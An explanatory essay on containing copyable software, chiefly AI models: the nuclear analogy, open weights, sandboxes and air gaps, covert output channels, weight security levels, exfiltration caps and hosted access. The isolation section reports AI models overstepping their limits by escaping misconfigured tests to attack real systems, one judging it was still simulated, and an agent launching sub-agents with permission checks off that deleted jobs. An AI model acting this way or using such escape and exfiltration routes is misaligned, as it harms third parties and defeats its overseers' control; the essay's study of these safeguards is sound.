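# Containment and access control for general-purpose software

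## Why copyable, general-purpose software is hard to contain

Software is hard to contain because a finished program is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, and a hospital and a thief may use the same file. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both hard to make. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which sustains an explosive chain reaction. Raising that share takes plants full of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. International control of nuclear weapons rests largely on watching these materials and plants, and software has no equivalent to watch. People have therefore proposed other controls on dangerous software, such as running it on isolated machines, letting customers use it without giving them a copy, releasing it in stages or restricting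 its export. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example, but governments had similar disputes over encryption decades earlier.

Nuclear technology is the standard example of a technology with a physical bottleneck, meaning a scarce material, machine or site that the technology needs and that someone can guard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps account of nuclear material. For each material it sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. If a state diverts that much highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect it within a month. In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

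Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are also bulky, so a transfer across a border is relatively easy to notice. They add that civil and military programmes diverge at a definite technical step, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. The United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich. Klyman and Piliero write that bomb-grade enrichment has no peaceful purpose. This overlooks the naval reactors that burn such fuel, but the distinction holds for most countries, so an inspector who finds bomb-grade enrichment has good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

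Unlike enriched uranium, a trained AI model can be easily copied. A file of 120 billion numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 60 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can transfer in about 80 minutes. The copy then runs on any machine with enough computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares chips that process data to centrifuges that enrich uranium, but finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a finished model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Someone with moderate expertise who downloads a finished model avoids that expense.

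A common objection to nuclear models for AI policy is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, and private actors do much of the research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz defends the comparison despite this objection, because working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. For software, it identifies what the other controls have to replace.

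### Two aims under one word

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, made containment the theme of *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Bhaskar. *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), a text from the book, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. The book adds monitoring to the list. Because containment is defined as an ability, a society can have it without using it. It also comes in degrees, since a government may be able to limit a technology that it could never close down.

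In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) uses "containment" to mean keeping AI safe and under control, rather than stopping it, through a mixture of engineering, law, treaties and company culture. He says only a few things, in particular rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, need to be put "into a sealed box".

Restricting who can get a technology is different from restricting what a program can do while it runs, such as which files it can open and which computers it can reach. Success at one does not bring success at the other. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a model acting on its own hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the model. A rule about which outsiders may have the model would not have helped, because OpenAI itself was running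 it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified copies of freely downloadable image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm comes from these programs producing what their users want, not from breaking into other systems, so isolating the running program would not reduce it.

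Suleyman's definition covers both aims. The argument that software cannot be contained is mainly about the first.

### Weights, copies and access

A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training repeatedly changes these numbers until the outputs improve. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

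An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. With hosted access, the software stays on the provider's computers. Customers send requests through a website, an app or another program, and receive only the answers. Many arrangements fall between full secrecy and full openness.

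Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. It costs far less than training from scratch, and people use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. The same procedure can remove a model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but those jobs go through the provider's system, where the provider can monitor or refuse them.

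A developer can roll back hosted software but cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published four months later and which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that once users have the file, they can copy it, alter it, host it themselves and pass it on, beyond the developer's sight or influence. A hosting site can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

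### The argument from the missing bottleneck

Suleyman's pessimism starts from history. Almost every foundational technology, he argues, becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads. Europe had one printing press when Gutenberg built his in the 1440s and around 1,000 some fifty years later. This is a pattern without a mechanism, and nuclear weapons look like an exception to it. In an interview for Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), Suleyman explained the exception by what the weapons require. They are expensive and complicated, and their makers must obtain and handle dangerous radioactive material, whereas AI software is increasingly cheap and within reach of millions. Set out as premises, the reasoning runs:

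1. Lasting control of a technology needs a scarce input that someone can guard.
2. Finished software has no such input, because whoever holds one copy can make more.
3. General-purpose software is useful to almost everyone, so demand for it arises everywhere, and a ban on harmful purposes cannot pick out a harmful version to forbid.
4. So the software will spread to whoever wants it, including people who will misuse it.

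Under Premise 1, a scarce input is necessary for control, so failures of nuclear control don't refute it. They show at most that a scarce input is not enough. A counterexample would be a technology with cheap and common inputs that nevertheless stayed rare for decades, or whose owners kept within agreed limits. Klyman and Piliero think it next to impossible to stop advanced models from spreading once they exist, but argue that governments can constrain behaviour where they cannot contain a technology, which suggests looking for counterexamples of the second kind. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, although neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how closely their forces operated, but not the ships they could have.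 Pledges alone are weak evidence against the premise, though. Stronger evidence would be a long record of compliance, which for software would have to include private persons, since they do not sign treaties.

The second premise applies only to finished software. Making a leading model still takes scarce chips, and whether controlling chips can make up for the difficulty of containing finished software is a separate question. Even for finished software, one kind of evidence against the premise would be that a copy is useless to most people who obtain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take resources and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. How much this matters depends on how fast hardware gets cheaper and models get smaller.

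The other possibility is that owners manage to guard the file itself. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A theft that nobody detected, or that a company kept quiet, would not appear in the public record, so the lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that the guarding works.

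Premise 3 makes two claims, one about demand and one about purposes. The download figures for gpt-oss-120b support the claim about demand, which would be weaker if few people took capable models that developers gave away. The claim about purposes is less settled. Suleyman and Bhaskar call general-purpose technologies "omni-use" and list this among the features that make containment harder. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Software has no step between beneficial and harmful use comparable to enriching reactor fuel into bomb-grade uranium.

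To disprove that claim, a developer would have to produce a model that lacks one dangerous ability, keeps its useful ones, and does not regain the dangerous one after a small amount of fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to do this by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues report that some of these attempts greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, while one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as attack and defence are in computer security.

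Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a copy eventually gets out or somebody builds a substitute, another system that provides the capability the first developer withheld. One escape is enough, because nobody can recall copies. Hatz recounts Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, whose security Soviet spies defeated. Ord infers that key ideas in AI would leak even under precautions like those at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Substitutes already exist for some capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by less than a year.

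A capability that stayed with its developer for many years, with no leak and no equivalent elsewhere, would be evidence against the conclusion that such software spreads. The conclusion is also imprecise because it includes no timeframe. It covers software that reaches everyone in ten weeks as well as software that takes ten years, and the difference matters a great deal to someone who has to repair vulnerable computers in the meantime.

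### How far nuclear weapons were contained

Suleyman disputes the view, taken so far in this section, that nuclear control has been a success. He writes that nuclear weapons "have never been truly contained" and cites the thousands of warheads still deployed and a long list of accidents and close calls, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to nuclear material that disappeared from a US government employee's car in 2017. He considers them at best a partial and uneasy exception to the rule that technologies spread.

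Recent figures support him. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states and an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. (Suleyman told Marketplace in 2023 that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven, which does not match SIPRI's list.) In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

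Iran is the clearest current case. According to the EU, it held 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November 2026, four Western governments complained that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to it the day before the bombing began.

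Nuclear controls leak even though there are tonnes of machinery to watch, which gives some reason to expect that controls on software will do worse. But the nuclear record also lowers the standard that a control on software has to meet. Some eighty years after the first bombs, nine states have nuclear weapons and one has used them in war, twice. Few people would call that record worthless because control is incomplete, and Klyman and Piliero think AI policymakers can hope for only a fraction of that success. The Iranian case shows that a physical bottleneck is still useful after control has broken down, because inspectors know what kind of material they have lost sight of, how much there was, and when they last verified it. Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to measure.

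## Sealing software off on isolated machines

An owner with no scarce material to guard can still guard the machines a program runs on. Isolation means running the program on machines with no outside connection, or only a tightly limited one. This can keep outsiders from reaching the program's file and keep the running program from reaching other people's computers.

### Air gaps and sandboxes

An air-gapped machine, or group of machines, has no network connection to the rest of the world, so data gets in or out only when somebody carries a drive or a sheet of paper. The owner assumes that no forgotten cable or wireless card connects it to the outside, and that whatever people carry in or out is harmless. Owners can do a good deal to prevent unwanted connections. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, would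 ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected rooms. It is harder to control what people carry, because an isolated site still needs updates, data and repairs.

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, although the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Researchers concluded that people had brought it in on portable drives. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. It also spread far beyond Natanz, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40 percent of them outside Iran. It did little damage elsewhere because it was designed to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

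AI companies have a similar difficulty with training data, much of which has to come from outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate staging area until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it. They concede that the best current checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A sandbox is a restricted environment on a machine that may have a network connection. Surrounding software decides which files the program inside can open, which other programs it can start and which computers it can reach. Web browsers run the code on web pages this way. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of university lecture slides, lists sandboxes alongside virtual machines, which are software imitations of a whole computer. Both are much cheaper than an air gap and much easier to work with, but the owner has to assume that the surrounding software has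 no serious flaw, is set up correctly and has not been switched off.

In 2026 the assumption that isolated machines are set up correctly failed repeatedly in tests of AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

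The letter also quotes an account of how the model Mythos 5 reasoned. The model worked out that, if its surroundings were real, releasing its software package would mean attacking real systems. It then decided that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. Making a test network more realistic makes this mistake more likely, because the model has fewer clues that it has left the test.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so no barrier failed. It ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and ten of the runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document. The same post describes a case inside Anthropic in which an employee's AI agent, because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, started further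 agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of the problem only from the deletion.

### Output as a way out

Even behind a flawless, correctly configured barrier, a useful program has to produce output, and output can carry information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as tax software, on confidential data. The customer wants the results but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem, as Lampson called it, is to constrain a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. He observed that a miscalculation leaves evidence in the results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

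Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write and an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service. A strict format for bills can cut the information hidden in them to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load that the program places on a shared machine. These may be slow and noisy, but information theory implies that any nonzero effect, however small, can carry a message reliably.

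Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would close every channel. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even reading a file or sharing a processor involves the operating system. He instead required every program that a confined program calls to be either confined too or trusted. The customer cannot confine the operating system and so has to trust it. Its designers would have to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method existed for finding them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

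For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine in advance what goes into them. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, as a company does when it issues a purchase order, and the operating system would slow the program or add pointless disk activity until its load matched the specification. This reduces performance. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead but that closing the covert ones carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson had already suggested a less demanding alternative: capping the rate at which a covert channel can carry information. Some AI companies now apply the same idea to model weights.

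In Lampson's problem, the caller is the potential victim. A company that worries about misuse of its AI model has the reverse problem, since the person who sends the request may use the answer to do harm. Even perfect confinement in Lampson's sense would still return the answer to that person.

Writers on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, have considered restricting the answers it can give. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) recounts Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion that such a system might answer only yes or no, which is one bit at a time. The worry is that the system could persuade its guards to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations and talked the people guarding it into letting it out. This is thin evidence about machines, because a human played the AI and the conversations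 were not published, but it is a reminder that a guard who reads the output is part of the barrier. The more the owner restricts the output, the less useful the system is, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits it was built to provide.

### Checking a program before letting it act

Instead of blocking output, an owner might inspect a program and let it act only if it is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general procedure can do this. Their proof borrows a result from 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. (If there were such a procedure, one could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite of the prediction.) The argument then goes as follows:

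1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T with an input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out some harmful act.
3. Running T by itself harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes, and this would work for every T and every I.
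5. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is complex enough to include any input such a program could have. Deciding whether the machine is safe would then involve deciding whether every program is safe.

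The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected to this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, and that much can be proved about those. A program that prints one sentence and stops is plainly safe. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI system, however capable, that never runs arbitrary programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about containing AI, also grants that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

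The theorem also leaves other options open. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A cautious owner needs only the first condition. A checker that rejects every program it cannot certify will turn away many harmless ones, but no theorem prevents it from being right about every program it accepts. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The proof also depends on programs being able to run forever. If a clock stops every program after a day, Turing's result no longer rules out a reliable checker, although checking a program may take as long as running it.

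The proof also doesn't show whether a barrier will hold. It assumes that an isolated program hurts nobody, and an air gap works without anyone deciding whether the program behind it is dangerous. The difficulty comes when the owner wants to use the program.

CSER's suggestion has become harder to adopt since 2021. AI agents now routinely write and run programs, and an agent barred from running new code would be much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point about formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works for narrow systems such as train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not do its job within such narrow limits. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even where no theorem shows that they must be. Owners therefore tend to restrict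 where an agent's code runs, which again means using sandboxes.

### Guarding the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could redistribute the model with its safeguards removed. The thief also avoids the cost of training. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

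After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels by which attackers a system could withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
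| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers of security |

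RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker than the table suggests. RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that such a system stops most of these operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some considered the SL3 measures enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion, and nobody has tested the upper ones against the attackers they are meant to stop.

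RAND points out that a single neglected copy can undo the protection of the others, because a thief will take the least protected one. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own laptops, which RAND's SL2 measures already rule out.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a standard it calls ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of attackers in scope, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. This scope roughly corresponds to SL3. The paper also criticises Anthropic for setting no numerical threshold that its measures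 must meet.

The position had not changed much by August 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic's risk report still treated sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack as out of scope. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, met that higher standard. Anthropic knows its own defences much better than its rivals', so its admission about itself is more reliable than its claim about the others. If both are right, nobody in the industry has fully reached SL4. Anthropic's 2026 policy nevertheless names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi thinks the company should try very hard to meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

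Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers' AI tools may improve faster than defences. Every restriction on ordinary customers, such as stricter identity checks, also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted requirements for SL5. They belong to a task force that includes contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design puts model development on an air-gapped network, where "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only approved, cryptographically signed code. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to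 a model but cannot access its weights.

Such a network has no outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly consider a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. The design may also rule out training one model across several distant sites, since any large transfer between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

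Even perfect security for a file does not protect the knowledge of how to make another one. RAND notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave the building with it. A later RAND report finds such know-how far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

### How long a model takes to leave

The size of a large model helps its owners because a larger file takes longer to send out of a building. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model of 2.8 trillion bytes (22.4 trillion bits) takes about 6.2 hours to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 259 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

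A company that limits outgoing traffic can therefore stretch a theft from one night to most of a year. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. Thiergart and colleagues propose that hardware enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attempt.

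The cap protects large files better than small ones. A 60-gigabyte file, the size of gpt-oss-120b, would get through the one-megabit connection in about five and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately crosses the boundary, and that the owner otherwise needs other controls.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends on how many people the model serves. If a conversation produces 200 bytes of text per second, a one-megabit connection can carry 625 conversations at once, which is enough for a large research group. A public service with a million simultaneous conversations would send out 1.6 gigabits per second. Its ordinary output would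 equal the size of the 2.8-trillion-byte model about every four hours, so no cap on volume could separate customers' answers from stolen weights.

A busy public service would have to check the content of its outputs as well as their volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes verifying a model's outputs, and aims to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Like Lampson's less demanding remedy, this slows leakage but is not claimed to stop it.

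None of these limits prevents harmful answers. A four-kilobyte answer crosses the one-megabit connection in about 0.03 seconds, so the connection could carry 700 million of them in the 259 days that transferring the whole model would take. Anyone who collects enough answers can also train another model on them, which is called distillation. Slowing the connection until a single answer took a day would make the model useless to everyone.

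### Software that got out

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company, and it still lost some of its hacking tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of them, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The next month somebody used that tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not yet installed it.

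It has never become publicly clear how the tools left the NSA, so the safeguard that failed cannbe identified from this case. The case does show that a state agency's resources do not guarantee security, and that stolen software can harm people with no connection to its owner. The comparison with AI is imperfect because hacking tools are tiny compared with the weights of a leading model, so a cap on outgoing data would have protected them much less than it would protect weights.

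In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, a copy appeared on a public forum, where anyone could download it. The leak required no break-in, because each approved researcher had a complete copy and could pass it on. RAND counts LLaMA as a known case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and mentions one other arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked that model.

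These leaks are consistent with what Bengio and colleagues found, that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, because in both cases the developer had chosen to distribute copies. Isolating Meta's own computers more strictly would have made no difference.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. For about two weeks they could send requests to Mythos Preview, but they never had its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

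## Giving people use of software without a copy

The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had nothing left to run once Anthropic shut them out, but researchers who had downloaded LLaMA could keep using it whatever Meta decided. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) builds a theory of AI release on this kind of difference. He proposes that developers let people use an AI system through an interface and prevent them from altering or copying it.

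### Software as information and as a tool

A model's weights are both information, which anyone with the file can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which on a suitable computer can draft an essay or sort social media posts by topic. Publishing the weights gives people both. A developer can instead keep the weights and run the model on users' requests, which gives people only the use of the tool. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

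Earlier proposals for careful AI release mostly concerned which information to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thinks selective disclosure works well for facts, since a government can reveal how many warheads it has and keep its other secrets. He thinks it works badly for know-how, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it however they like, so in his words "there exists no sweet spot" where users know enough to achieve only the good purposes.

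Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the code that produces text. This blocked all replies, including harmless ones, for anyone without that code, but people who found a substitute online could use the whole chatbot. Shevlane allows that those who took the trouble may have been more responsible on average, but he considers withholding the code a very imprecise way to control use.

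DialoGPT is an easy case for Shevlane, because the missing code was generic and had nothing to do with offensiveness. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is slightly harder. The company first published only small versions of this text generator, which it expected to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at nearly everything else. The filtering experiments that Casper and colleagues describe challenge Shevlane's claim more seriously, since they are meant to remove only the dangerous knowledge and have had some success. So his claim is probably too strong as a general law, but it fits computer security well, because a defender looking for a flaw does the same work as an attacker.

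Nobody can recall a copy, which matters all the more because developers are bad at forecasting how people will use a new system. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are irreversible. A developer who hosts a model can wait for the effects to appear and then narrow or withdraw access.

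### Two families of control

Shevlane divides the controls into two families. One of them, use controls, determines who may use the system, for what, and how much. These controls can be part of the software or part of the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. The second option is cheaper and leaves the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else.

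OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a text model that it hosted from 2020, show how fine these distinctions can be. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a chatbot by putting a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the model declines a question about politics. OpenAI could see the text that the developer's program sent, so it could in principle notice if the chatbot began answering other kinds of questions. In late 2022 OpenAI released an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT. A provider can easily loosen or tighten rules of this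 kind.

The other family, controls on modification and reproduction, protects the first. Users who can retrain a model can remove the restrictions its developer built in, and those who can reproduce it can offer it to others without checking who they are. Developers can put some locks on copies that run on a user's own machine, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle" and prefers hosting. The basic measures for a hosted model are to keep the weights and training code private and to secure the servers.

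A host can still allow supervised fine-tuning and some inspection. Researchers studying a model's inner workings could upload an analysis program for the provider to run, then receive the results. Shevlane does not settle how much these results could reveal before they helped somebody rebuild the model. He also concedes that hosting costs more than many academic groups can afford, and suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets access to what.

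### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tester at a small security firm wants Claude to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a client's server. Anthropic's ordinary models would probably refuse. Their safeguards block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The firm therefore has to apply for special access under the rules on Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

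The first step is an identity check. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small firm without an industry accreditation also needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The check stops anonymous applicants and makes it harder to come back under a new name after a ban, but it does not reveal what an established firm intends to do.

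The firm's tier then determines what its staff may ask for. Exploit development needs Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers, which covers up to 75 people in a designated part of the firm's account. If the firm exceeds that limit, everyone in it loses this access until the number comes back down. The firm must also turn off API keys, the strings of characters that let a program log in, because thieves can easily reuse them. A colleague outside the approved group, or a thief with an old key, therefore gets only what the ordinary safeguards allow. Because the server belongs to a client, the firm needs a further approval, under which its own staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished work. This prevents an approved firm from quietly reselling its access.

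Automatic filters may still block an approved user's request for an exploit. A quota, which limits how many requests an account can make, would not stop it, because a single exploit takes few requests. Quotas work against people who need many answers, and Shevlane recommends them mainly against attempts to copy a model.

Anthropic also keeps a record of the exchange, unless the customer has an exemption. The record doesn't block a request when it arrives, but staff can later use it to see a pattern that no single request shows, such as one account probing dozens of unrelated companies. Customers may reasonably worry about what else the provider does with the record. In October 2026 OpenAI told members of its security programme that it would use some of their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better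 performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that this angered users who feared that OpenAI would use their work to compete with them. A safety lead at the company then said that customers could still opt out of training, and that OpenAI wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

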